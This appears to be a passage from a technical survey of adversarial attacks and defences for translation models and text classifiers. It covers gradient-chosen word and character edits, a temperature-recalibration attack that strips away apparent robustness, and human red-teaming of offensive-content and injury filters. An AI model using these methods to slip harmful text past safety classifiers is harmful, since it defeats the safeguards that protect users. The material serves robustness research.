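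Suppose a source word has the embedding $(1, 0)$. One altered version of the sentence replaces it with a word at $(1.5, 0.5)$, and the other keeps it. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the model receives $(1.3, 0.3)$, which is not the embedding of any word. In the Chinese-English experiments, AdvGen altered a quarter of the source positions in each version. If it picks positions independently for each version, about 38% of positions have a substitute in only one version, and about 6% have one in both. The mixture therefore has changes at more positions than either altered sentence, but the changes are weaker.

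For the Chinese-English model, the researchers drew $\lambda$ from a distribution centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.12, so most mixtures were close to even. The classifier defences ASCC and DNE use a related idea, mixing the embeddings of a word's synonyms.

The program also drops easy examples from the adversarial loss, and drops more as training goes on. The loss includes every example at first, but after 250,000 steps of Chinese-English training it would include only the half with the highest losses.

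#### Mixing real sentence pairs

A second part of *AdvAug* involves no adversarial examples. It takes two unrelated sentence pairs from the training data, pads the shorter sentences, and mixes the source embeddings, the decoder inputs and the target probabilities in the same proportion. This is mixup, a technique from image classification that MixADA also applied to text classifiers. The complete objective is

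$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{mixup}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}},$$

plus a language-model loss. The researchers dropped the training of the target-side language model to save time, and the whole method still took about 3.3 times as long as ordinary training.

#### Where the gains came from

The table gives the mean BLEU over the five Chinese-to-English test sets that the 2019 paper used. The ordinary Transformer is the 2020 baseline.

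| Training | Mean BLEU | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.26 | |
| Embedding perturbation on both sides | 43.93 | 0.67 |
| Mixup of real pairs | 43.96 | 0.70 |
| Clean pairs and mixup of real pairs | 44.91 | 1.65 |
| Doubly adversarial | 44.98 | 1.72 |
| Clean pairs and mixed adversarial versions | 46.73 | 3.47 |
| Full AdvAug | 47.07 | 3.81 |

The paper's headline gain of 4.92 points is the largest on any of these sets. For English to French, the gains were 2.25 and 3.34 points on two test sets. For English to German, they were 2.27 points on the test set and 1.40 on the validation set.

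Mixing real sentence pairs, without searching for damaging words, did about as well as doubly adversarial training, scoring 28.58 against 28.34 on the English-German test set. This strengthens the suspicion that much of the 2019 gain on clean text came from regularisation rather than from the attack.

The adversarial mixtures did considerably better, and the mixing seems to be the reason. Training on two altered versions of each pair without mixing them gave no gain over the 2019 method. A test with different distributions for $\lambda$ also suggests that mixing matters. With one setting, about two thirds of the draws fall within 0.1 of either 0 or 1, so the mixture is usually close to a single altered sentence. That model scored 47.06 on the validation set, almost the same as the 46.95 of doubly adversarial training. The model trained on even blends scored 47.89.

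When training already included adversarial mixtures, adding mixup of real sentence pairs raised the mean score by only 0.34 points and lowered the score on the 2003 set from 48.73 to 47.96. It raised the validation score by 1.37 points, but the researchers also used the validation set to choose their settings.

As in the 2019 paper, the main comparisons include no control with randomly chosen substitutes, so they do not show how much AdvGen's gradient contributes.

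### Higher scores and smaller losses under noise

*AdvAug* repeats the 2019 test, in which a program replaces a share of the words with words that have similar embeddings. It reports that its method has the highest BLEU at every noise level and concludes that the method is more robust than all the others. A model that translates clean text better can score highest on noisy text even if the noise lowers its score just as much, so the table also shows how many points each model lost.

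| Training | Clean | 15% swapped | Lost at 5% | Lost at 10% | Lost at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.59 | 35.71 | 3.05 | 5.75 | 8.88 |
| Perturbed source embeddings | 45.11 | 36.44 | 3.00 | 5.72 | 8.67 |
| Perturbed source and decoder embeddings | 45.75 | 38.78 | 1.71 | 4.50 | 6.97 |
| Doubly adversarial | 46.95 | 39.89 | 2.75 | 5.24 | 7.06 |
| AdvAug | 49.26 | 41.76 | 1.73 | 4.55 | 7.50 |

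With 15% of the words swapped, AdvAug's score dropped more from its clean level than that of either doubly adversarial training or the method of Sato and colleagues. It still led both methods at that level because it had scored higher on clean text. With fewer words swapped, AdvAug held up better than doubly adversarial training. Its lead over that method was 2.31 points on clean text, 3.33 with 5% of the words swapped, 3.00 with 10% and 1.87 with 15%. AdvAug did not hold up better than Sato and colleagues' method at any noise level.

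Doubly adversarial training and the other two methods all kept about 85% of their clean score at the highest noise level, compared with 80% for ordinary training. The differences among the three are small enough that another training run might reorder them. AdvAug is still the better choice for someone who only wants the best translation of a noisy sentence, because that user cares about the absolute score.

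Training on perturbed embeddings protected against real word swaps about as well as training on replaced words did, even though perturbed embeddings don't correspond to real words. Takase and Kiyono found almost no such protection in their English-German tests. Their swaps probably moved the embeddings further, because they inserted random words, which usually lie much further from the original than the words with similar embeddings used as noise in this table.

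### Attacks on a character-level model

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, used gradients to tailor attacks to the models they had trained, whereas the noise in that test was not tailored to any model. They cite a 2017 case in which Israel arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's system translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them". The system had mistaken one word for another that differs by one character.

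The translation model builds the representation of each source word from its letters. The attack extends HotFlip so that it can also insert, delete and swap characters. The gradient estimates had a correlation of 0.61 with the true increases in loss, which is good enough for a rough ranking. The attack is not allowed to turn a word into another known word. For example, changing the German "nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked) should change the translation, so a different output would not reveal a fault.

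An attacker may also want to cause a specific mistranslation. The researchers got their German-to-English model to output "psychopath" instead of "therapist" by changing "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut". When the goal was only to remove a given word from the translation of a French sentence, successful attacks with the gradient method changed an average of 1.9 characters, compared with 7.7 for random edits.

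For adversarial training, the program edits every word of a sentence once, choosing all the edits after a single backward pass. The model then trains on both the clean and the edited sentences, which takes about three times as long as ordinary training. The table compares this method with training on random edits of the same four kinds, in the same proportions. "Attacked" means that a new gradient attack changed every word of the test sentences.

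| Training | French clean | French attacked | German clean | German attacked | Czech clean | Czech attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.54 | 5.36 | 31.81 | 5.50 | 26.44 | 5.93 |
| Random edits | 34.48 | 13.60 | 28.27 | 10.79 | 22.31 | 8.60 |
| Gradient-chosen edits | 37.15 | 31.94 | 31.81 | 26.51 | 25.53 | 19.42 |

This is close to the control that the doubly adversarial experiments lack, and here the gradient made a large difference. Training on random edits roughly doubled the very low scores under attack, while training on gradient-chosen edits raised them to between 76% and 86% of the same model's clean score. Gradient-chosen edits lowered the score on clean text by less than one BLEU point, and random edits lowered it by more than three. Part of that difference may come from the data, because the paper specifies that the gradient-trained model also trained on clean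 sentences but does not specify this for the random-edit model.

The gains under attack probably overstate the models' robustness, because the test attack chose all its edits from one backward pass, as in training. Ebrahimi and colleagues had stronger attacks that recompute the gradient after each edit. They used these to remove and replace words, but did not test the defended models against them. Huang and colleagues' exhaustive tests on typos showed how much testing with the same attack used in training can overstate a classifier's robustness.

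### Attacks that keep the meaning of the source

If every word in a sentence is edited, even a person may struggle to read it, so a poor translation does not prove that the model is faulty. Michel and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the damage to the translation and the similarity between the original and edited source sentences add up to more than 1. The damage is the fraction of its score that the translation loses, or zero if the score does not fall.

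Suppose an attack lowers a translation's score from 60 to 45, so the damage is 0.25. If the altered source sentence has a similarity of 0.87 to the original, the sum of damage and similarity is 1.12 and the attack succeeds. If the similarity is 0.70, the sum is 0.95 and the attack fails, although the translation is just as bad.

To choose a similarity score, the researchers asked speakers of French and English to rate how well pairs of sentences matched in meaning. The character-based score chrF correlated better with the ratings than BLEU did (0.59 versus 0.42 for French and 0.50 versus 0.36 for English), but it is still a rough substitute for human judgement.

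#### Which attacks pass

Michel and colleagues attacked LSTMs and Transformers by changing three words per sentence in French, German and Czech text. Only swapping letters inside words consistently gave an average sum above 1. The average never exceeded 1 when they replaced words with one of their ten nearest neighbours in the model's embedding space. For the word-based French-to-English Transformer, for example, it was 0.78 + 0.19 = 0.97.

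The methods above were tested on swaps between words with similar embeddings. If such swaps often change the meaning, this result implies that some of the BLEU lost on noisy text reflects the changed source rather than a weakness in the model. But chrF also gives typos higher scores than synonyms, because a misspelt word shares most of its characters with the original, while a true synonym may share none. When the researchers measured source similarity with METEOR, which accounts for synonyms, nearest-neighbour swaps scored higher than letter swaps for Czech and German, but not for French.

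Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, used reinforcement learning instead of gradients to find attacks of this kind. Reinforcement learning can directly optimize for a lower score on a measure such as BLEU. They report attacking a recurrent model and a Transformer while preserving the meaning of the source.

#### Training on fair and unfair attacks

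Michel and colleagues then trained LSTM models on two kinds of altered sentences. One attack could replace a word with any other word, which often destroyed the meaning, and the other could only swap letters. The loss was a weighted sum of the losses on the clean and the altered sentence, and training took less than twice as long as usual. The table shows the results with equal weights. "Damage" is the average percentage of its chrF score that a translation loses under a letter-swap attack, so lower is better.

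| Training | French: clean chrF | Damage | German: clean chrF | Damage | Czech: clean chrF | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.67 | 23.6 | 49.30 | 24.9 | 44.21 | 24.1 |
| Any replacement word | 55.55 | 24.9 | 48.60 | 27.3 | 43.68 | 26.5 |
| Letter swaps | 55.88 | 16.1 | 49.14 | 20.2 | 44.57 | 20.4 |

Training on letter swaps reduced the damage by between a sixth and a third and hardly affected performance on clean text. Training on arbitrary replacements made the models slightly more vulnerable to letter swaps.

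When training included no clean sentences, arbitrary replacements lowered clean chrF by 2.3 to 3.2 points, while letter swaps lowered it by less than half a point. The researchers attribute the harm from arbitrary replacements to changes in the source sentence that make the reference no longer an acceptable translation. Giving clean sentences half the weight removed most of the harm. Doubly adversarial training also has the problem of mismatched references, but it has the same safeguard, so they probably do little harm to its performance on clean text.

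The protection against letter swaps is narrow, because the training mainly taught the models to cope with gaps in the sentence. These models had a fixed vocabulary of whole words, and the attack only made misspellings outside it, so every misspelt word reached the model as the same "unknown word" symbol. Models that split words into smaller units were already less vulnerable to letter swaps, but the researchers did not retrain those. They also tested the retrained models only against letter swaps, so the experiment does not show whether the training would help against an attacker who replaces words with real synonyms.

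## Classifier defences compared under the same attacks

Most of the classifier experiments above tested only a few defences, and readers can't combine their scores into one ranking because each study used its own synonym list, query cap and limit on how much of a text the attack could change. These choices can decide the result.

Differences in the rules for acceptable substitutes distorted the comparison between attacks. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for the genetic attack, but TextFooler accepted less similar substitutes. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, ran both search methods under TextFooler's rules against BERT on Rotten Tomatoes snippets. The genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of texts and TextFooler's search on 91.1%, so looser rules explain TextFooler's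 apparent lead. TextFooler's search still needed far fewer queries, with 77 per text compared with 3,226 for the genetic search.

A table in Bouri and Saoud's *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* also probably compares defences tested under different attack settings. It reports 90.6% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler for their own model, BERT trained with a Growth Bound Matrix, and 45.3% for FreeLB++, a modified FreeLB. Of the eleven scores that the table shares with the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues, ten match to within half a point, so Bouri and Saoud probably took them from there. They tested their own model on 500 reviews with TextFooler's default settings, whereas the benchmark used 1,000 reviews and limited both the number of queries and the number of words changed. The exception among the shared scores is SAFER, which has 9.5% in the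 newer table but 39.5% in the benchmark. The benchmark figure is nearly four times the score of an undefended BERT.

### Eleven defences on BERT

Li and colleagues trained BERT with eleven defences and attacked every model under the same limits. TextFooler and TextBugger took their substitutes from nearby word vectors, and BERT-Attack used words that BERT predicted would fit the context. The limits were:

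- at most 50 substitutes per word
- at most 30% of the words changed on AG News and 10% on IMDB, which is about 13 words of an average news text and 21 of an average review
- a sentence similarity of at least 0.84 between the original and the altered text
- at most 50 queries per word of the text, or about 2,200 for an average news text and 10,400 for an average review.

The researchers chose 50 substitutes because accuracy under attack hardly fell any further beyond that number.

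The defences could not use the attackers' synonym list, so those that needed a list used one built from different word vectors. Even so, about 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appeared in the attackers' list, and for those words the attackers' list contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms.

The table gives accuracy, in percent, on clean text and under two of the attacks. PGD-K is projected gradient descent on the embeddings, and TA-VAT and InfoBERT also perturb embeddings.

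| Training | AG News: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Altered texts added | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| MixADA | 94.3 | 37.5 | 39.1 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.6 |
| PGD-K | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
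| TA-VAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 19.2 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 11.3 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

Every defence raised accuracy under both attacks, and most changed clean accuracy by about a point or less. FreeLB was designed to improve clean accuracy, but it also raised accuracy under TextFooler's word swaps by 12.5 points on AG News and 19.1 on IMDB.

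The ranking of the defences depends heavily on the dataset and the attack. Adding altered texts again worked much better on AG News, where it gave the second-best result under TextFooler, than on IMDB, where it gave one of the worst. This method also had an advantage, because the defender must know the attack to generate the texts. FreeLB++ led under TextFooler and TextBugger on both datasets, but on AG News under BERT-Attack it came seventh and scored below plain FreeLB. Small differences mean little, because an accuracy near 30% measured on 1,000 texts has a margin of error of about three points.

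DNE and ASCC did much worse here than in their own papers, in large part because their synonym lists differed from the attackers' list. When Li and colleagues let the defences use the attackers' list, accuracy on AG News under TextFooler rose from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE, from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC and from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER.

### What FreeLB++ changes

FreeLB keeps its perturbation within a length limit $\epsilon$. Li and colleagues removed the limit and took more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. Without the limit, $t$ steps of length $\alpha$ can move the perturbation by at most $t\alpha$, so the number of steps determines how far the search can go.

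The limit on perturbation size, $\epsilon$, strongly affected the results. In a separate test on AG News, FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler was 30.5% with $\epsilon = 0.01$, 36.1% with 0.1 and 45.8% with 1. Removing the limit also gave 45.8%, because the steps never took the perturbation as far as 1. For PGD-K, raising $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.1 increased accuracy from 21.8% to 43.6%. The low PGD-K score in the benchmark is therefore due more to the small radius than to a weakness of the method, since such a small ball around a word's embedding contains none of its synonyms.

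Li and colleagues state that clean accuracy also rose with $\epsilon$, but FreeLB's fell slightly, from 95.4% to 94.9%. When they varied the number of steps instead, clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps and FreeLB++'s robustness at 30. The settings that give the best clean accuracy therefore differ from those that give the most robustness. Choosing the more robust settings lowers clean accuracy only a little, but 30 steps take roughly ten times as long as the two or three that Zhu and colleagues used on GLUE.

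The comparison probably favours FreeLB++ somewhat, because its designers ran the benchmark and gave the other methods the settings from their original papers. FreeLB's settings had been used to raise clean GLUE scores.

### Gains that come from hindering the search

An attack can fail because no damaging substitution exists or because the search can't find one. The benchmark contains a clear case of the second. SAFER and RanMASK classify random copies of a text, then combine the results by averaging the classifier's raw scores or by counting votes. Li and colleagues averaged scores in the main comparison. When they switched SAFER to votes, its accuracy on AG News under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 78.6%, with the same classifier and clean accuracy. The same change raised the accuracy of a RanMASK version that hides only 5% of the words from 21.5% to 68.6%.

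TextFooler relies on detecting small drops in confidence, which voting often hides. If all 100 copies still receive the correct label after a substitution, the vote stays the same even if some copies are now closer to being misclassified. The researchers say that comparing voting methods with other defences may therefore be unfair, since there were no effective attacks on voting.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found that some adversarial training methods produce the same effect by accident. They argue that a model whose confidence is nearly always close to 100%, or nearly always close to an even split between labels, gives an attack too little information to guide its search.

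#### How confidence hides a weakness

A classifier turns its raw scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function. Dividing the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, changes the confidence without changing the predicted label:

$$P(c \mid x; T) = \frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}.$$

Suppose the correct label's logit in a two-label classifier leads the other label's by 4. At $T = 1$, the correct label's probability is 98.2%. If a substitution cuts the lead to 3, the probability falls to 95.3% and the attack keeps the substitution. At $T = 0.01$, the leads become 400 and 300, and a computer rounds both probabilities to exactly 1. The attack measures no effect and may discard a useful substitution, although temperature doesn't change the point at which the predicted label flips. A very high temperature pushes all the probabilities towards 50%, where rounding can also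 hide the differences.

One cause of such overconfidence is gradient normalisation, a step in Danskin Descent Direction (DDi), an adversarial training method from computer vision. On Rotten Tomatoes, a DeBERTa model trained with DDi averaged 99.97% confidence on clean text and 99.91% on altered text, while an ordinary model's confidence fell from 97% to 86%. Adding gradient normalisation to ordinary training produced almost the same overconfidence.

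#### Recalibrating before the attack

Raina and colleagues tested whether the apparent robustness was real by repairing the confidence first:

1. The attacker collects the model's logits on labelled validation texts.
2. The attacker finds the temperature that gives the correct labels the highest likelihood.
3. The attack runs on a copy of the model with its logits divided by this temperature.
4. The researchers give the resulting texts to the original model and count its errors.

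The table shows DeBERTa's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes under two attacks, before and after this calibration.

| Training | Clean | TextFooler: before | after | PWWS: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 17.8 | | 20.4 | |
| Ordinary, with a very low temperature in use | 89.0 | 54.4 | 17.8 | 59.3 | 20.5 |
| Ordinary, with gradient normalisation | 88.6 | 47.2 | 18.8 | 53.0 | 21.4 |
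| DDi | 87.9 | 56.5 | 18.4 | 61.1 | 23.1 |
| PGD, with gradient normalisation | 88.6 | 58.0 | 17.7 | 64.5 | 25.2 |
| ASCC, with gradient normalisation | 87.8 | 54.3 | 15.1 | 64.0 | 23.5 |

The low-temperature model gives every text the same label as the ordinary model, so it can't be any more robust. Yet its score under TextFooler was three times as high before calibration, which removed the whole difference.

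Calibration did not work as well on models with artificially low confidence. For these, Raina and colleagues searched for the temperature at which an attack on validation texts did the most damage. Using that temperature brought the models' scores back close to the ordinary model's. The search needs many more queries, so the operator of an online classifier would be more likely to notice it.

#### What gain survives

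The usual versions of PGD and FreeLB, without gradient normalisation, improved accuracy modestly. Under TextFooler, accuracy was 17.8% with ordinary training, 19.9% with PGD and 19.5% with FreeLB. Under PWWS, it was 20.4%, 26.7% and 24.6%. PGD's average confidence was close to the ordinary model's, so its gains are unlikely to be this kind of illusion. Adding texts altered by DeepWordBug, a character-level attack, raised accuracy under that attack from 20.1% to 37.4%, but raised accuracy under TextFooler to only 22.4%.

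A simpler change to training did better. Raina and colleagues divided the logits by a temperature of 200 during training, so the model had to push them much further apart to reach a low loss. After calibration, ordinary training with this change scored 26.8% under TextFooler and 31.5% under PWWS, with about one point less clean accuracy. They describe the change as complementary to adversarial training, because adding it to each adversarial method improved the score under every attack not used in that method's training. But the combinations hardly beat the high temperature alone. Combining it with PGD, for example, gave 24.6% under TextFooler and 31.5% under PWWS.

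That study did not test FreeLB++, and Li and colleagues did not calibrate their models before attacking them. Some of FreeLB++'s large lead could therefore be an illusion of this kind, though no result here shows this.

### Do the altered texts still mean the same?

All these scores are valid only if the original label is still correct after the attack. Jin and colleagues based their claim that TextFooler preserves meaning and grammar on 100 test sentences for each of two tasks. Two judges per task rated each altered sentence as similar to the original, dissimilar or ambiguous. Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below their proposed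 minimum of 4. In one altered review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found that half of TextFooler's texts had more errors than the originals.

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's rules. Substitutes needed a word similarity of at least 0.9, altered texts needed a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and the grammar checker had to find no new errors. Average ratings rose to about 4, but the success rate against BERT on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Removing the word-similarity rule had the largest effect, raising the success rate on IMDB from 13.9% to 87.1%. The benchmark required a sentence similarity of only 0.84, so its attacks probably included many substitutions that these rules would exclude.

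Morris and colleagues added altered texts to the Rotten Tomatoes training set, using either 7,382 from TextFooler or 825 better ones from the stricter version of the attack. Neither set changed BERT's robustness significantly. TextFooler's texts slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered texts, while the stricter version's texts slightly raised it.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) analysed synonym-based attacks in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They combined human judgements of single substitutions with a probability calculation and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks failed to preserve meaning. However, an attack that changes the meaning can still be a fair test of a classifier if the correct label stays the same. For example, replacing "superb" with "decent" changes what a review means but leaves it positive.

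Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured the labels directly. They showed 378 people original and altered reviews from nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. The participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts. The paper emphasises that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class, but they also disagreed with the label of 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 points. The results varied widely between attacks:

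| Text shown | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| PSO | 63.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% |

Participants' accuracy in labelling the sentiment of TextFooler's reviews was not significantly different from their accuracy on the originals, which supports using the attack to compare sentiment classifiers even though it often damages the meaning. Their accuracy on BAE's reviews was close to guessing. If BERT-Attack's texts in the benchmark were similar to those in this study, some of the "errors" they caused were labels that readers would also have chosen. The evidence is less direct for AG News, because participants judged only reviews and the benchmark and this study limited the attacks differently.

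#### Does an attacker need to write well?

Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study also recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as altered by a computer. The researchers conclude that existing attacks are impractical when people read the altered text, because a phishing email in awkward English will arouse suspicion and hate speech has no effect if nobody perceives it as hateful.

That argument depends on what the attacker wants. Morris and colleagues themselves give the example of someone distributing illegal copies of a document, whose readers know the text has changed and don't care as long as they can understand it. Such an attacker can ignore grammar and style, so testing with the strict version of TextFooler would underestimate the threat. But even this attacker has to preserve the content that made the text worth blocking, so the objection does not justify attacks such as BAE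 that often change the label.

According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), ungrammatical text may be acceptable only as training material, while practical attacks should use correct grammar and preserve the original meaning.

### Newer comparisons and adapted attacks

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, compared defences on six datasets covering sentiment, paraphrases, inference and commonsense questions. They ran TextFooler and TextBugger at default settings on entire test sets rather than samples. They did not test FreeLB++, so their results do not show whether it still performs best.

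PGD helped much less than in the 2021 benchmark. On SST-2, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.6% to 8.7% for BERT, from 7.8% to 8.8% for RoBERTa and from 8.6% to 8.7% for DeBERTa. The limit on perturbation size probably does not explain the difference, because five steps of length 0.03 from a small random start could not have reached the limit of 1. PGD therefore ran effectively without a limit, but with far fewer steps than FreeLB++ takes. The datasets and attack settings also differ from those of 2021.

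The best results came from Raina and colleagues' high-temperature training, here with a temperature of 10, and from a variant that adjusts the temperature to the model's uncertainty. Wang and Lin say the variant lowers the temperature when the model is uncertain, but their formula raises it. With two labels, the temperature stays between 10 and about 10.35, so the variant should behave much like the original.

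The evaluation Wang and Lin describe does not include calibrating the models before the attack. Raina and colleagues added that step to their tests of high-temperature training because well-separated logits can produce extreme confidence. These methods' lead over PGD may therefore be partly an illusion, although the calibrated results from 2024 suggest that some of it is real.

Newer defences are often still tested against old attacks. Wang and Lin note that the TextAttack software contained only attacks from before 2021. *RTD-Guard* (2026) introduces a program for detecting altered texts and tests it against TextFooler, its strict version, PWWS and BAE. These attacks use no information about the defence, whereas a determined attacker would look for its weak point.

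*RedHerring Attack* (2025) shows how much adapting an attack to the defence can matter for detectors. The attack alters texts so that the detector gives the wrong answer while the classifier stays right. It lowered the accuracy of three detectors by averages of 39, 61 and 36 points, while the classifier's accuracy stayed the same or rose. An operator who sees the detector and classifier disagree may stop trusting the detector. For adversarially trained classifiers, the calibration test is a simple attack that is also adapted to the defence.

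## Trials with people attacking the classifier

Attack programs change words or characters within fixed rules, whereas a person can rewrite the whole text, use knowledge of the world and switch tactics when one stops working. People can also tell whether the original label still fits a rewritten text. Programs often get this wrong, as readers' ratings of synonym swaps showed. Researchers can also measure robustness by how long people take to find a failure.

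### Offensive messages written to fool a classifier

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, asked crowd workers to fool a classifier that detects offensive messages, then retrained it on the messages that succeeded:

1. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, each labelled offensive or safe.
2. Workers wrote messages that they considered offensive but that the classifier marked as safe. "Offensive" meant not acceptable in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online. Workers could score up to five points, with two tries at each.
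3. After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the researchers mixed them with nine times as many safe ones and trained a new classifier on these and all the earlier data.
4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 twice. The new messages had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one.

The workers' average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. In the later rounds, workers had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one. This barely made the task harder, because fewer than 1% of the messages fooled the latest classifier but not the original.

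The researchers also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier. About 18% of these messages contained a word from a list of obscenities, compared with 2.6% in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third. Workers who had to fool the classifier relied more on negation, figurative language and knowledge of the world, which synonym lists do not provide.

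The table gives F1 scores for offensive messages. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are offensive) with recall (the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags). A perfect score is 100.

| Test messages | Wikipedia data only | Ordinary messages added | Adversarial messages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
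| Adversarial, round 1 | 0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |

The zeros are there by design, since every adversarial message had to fool the original classifier.

The gap in the last row is large partly because the adversarial model had trained on other messages from the same round. A fairer comparison uses the model that trained only on first-round adversarial messages. It scored 32.1 on the third round, more than twice the score of the model trained on three times as many ordinary messages. Training on messages that had fooled a classifier therefore helped more than training on additional offensive messages. But even the final model missed half of the offensive messages in the third-round test set.

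The adversarial model also flagged more safe messages. According to the reported precision and recall, it caught 275 of the 300 offensive messages in the ordinary test set and wrongly flagged 82 of the 2,700 safe ones. The model trained on ordinary messages caught 256 and wrongly flagged 26.

The gain in robustness shrank when Dinan and colleagues let workers reply within a conversation, where a harmless-looking sentence can be an insult. Workers averaged 2.89 points against the final classifier, compared with 1.6 against the previous version in the third round. The attack may have been even easier, since the paper's appendix reports that 76.8% of these replies got past both classifiers. That rate would imply a score of about 4.7 with two tries per point.

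### A filter for injuries in stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) aimed to build a classifier that almost never fails, even under attack. They chose a harmless task to stand in for one where an error would be catastrophic. A language model added one sentence to three-sentence excerpts from fan fiction, and the classifier had to reject any added sentence that introduced a physical injury to a character. After a rejection, the language model generated another sentence.

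The classifier was a DeBERTa model with 304 million parameters. It first trained on 166,210 labelled examples, about 10% of which contained an injury. The researchers then added three sets of adversarial examples, one after another:

- 1,492 examples that contractors wrote by hand
- 12,514 paraphrases of such examples that GPT-3 generated and the classifier accepted as harmless
- 4,904 examples that contractors rewrote with the help of a tool.

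The tool highlighted the words with the largest gradients and suggested replacements, sorted by how much each lowered the classifier's score. It did much of the searching that a program such as HotFlip does, while a person decided whether the edited text still described an injury.

People labelled every example before the classifier trained on it. They found an injury in 46% of the handwritten examples, 62% of the tool-assisted ones and 21% of the paraphrases, so many of the "adversarial" examples were not failures. Each time the researchers added a set, they removed the same number of ordinary examples to keep the amount of training data constant.

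#### The conservative threshold

The classifier outputs a probability of injury, and the filter rejects any sentence whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the lowest threshold that would not make the stories noticeably worse. Contractors compared filtered continuations with unfiltered ones, and a tie counted as half a win for each. A win rate of 50% for the filtered continuations would mean that filtering did not reduce quality. The researchers chose the lowest threshold at which they were confident that the rate stayed above 48%.

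The thresholds were about 0.2%, so the filter would reject even a sentence that the classifier rated 99.7% likely to be harmless. In a test on 5,000 excerpts, continuations that passed the final classifier won 49.4% of comparisons, a loss of quality too small to detect reliably.

At the low threshold, the filter rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. It rejected between 50% and 60% of all the language model's proposed sentences, so the model had to write at least two, on average, for each one kept. This takes extra computation but hardly affects quality, because a story can continue in many harmless ways. When people write the messages, a filter can't generate a replacement for one it rejects, so the same threshold would block about a quarter of users' harmless messages. Ziegler and colleagues leave open whether strict thresholds would work as well on other tasks.

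#### Twice the time to find a failure

The table shows the average time contractors took to find a text with an injury that the classifier accepted. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Attack | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to break the classifier, both with and without the tool. But the tool almost cancelled this gain. Contractors who had it broke the adversarially trained classifier in 26 minutes, not much longer than they had needed to break the original without the tool.

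The training did not make the classifier worse on ordinary text. The researchers tested the original and final classifiers, at their low thresholds, on 100,033 new, unaltered examples, of which 2,447 contained an injury. Each classifier missed two injuries, and they rejected similar shares of the harmless examples, 25.5% for the original and 24.5% for the final one.

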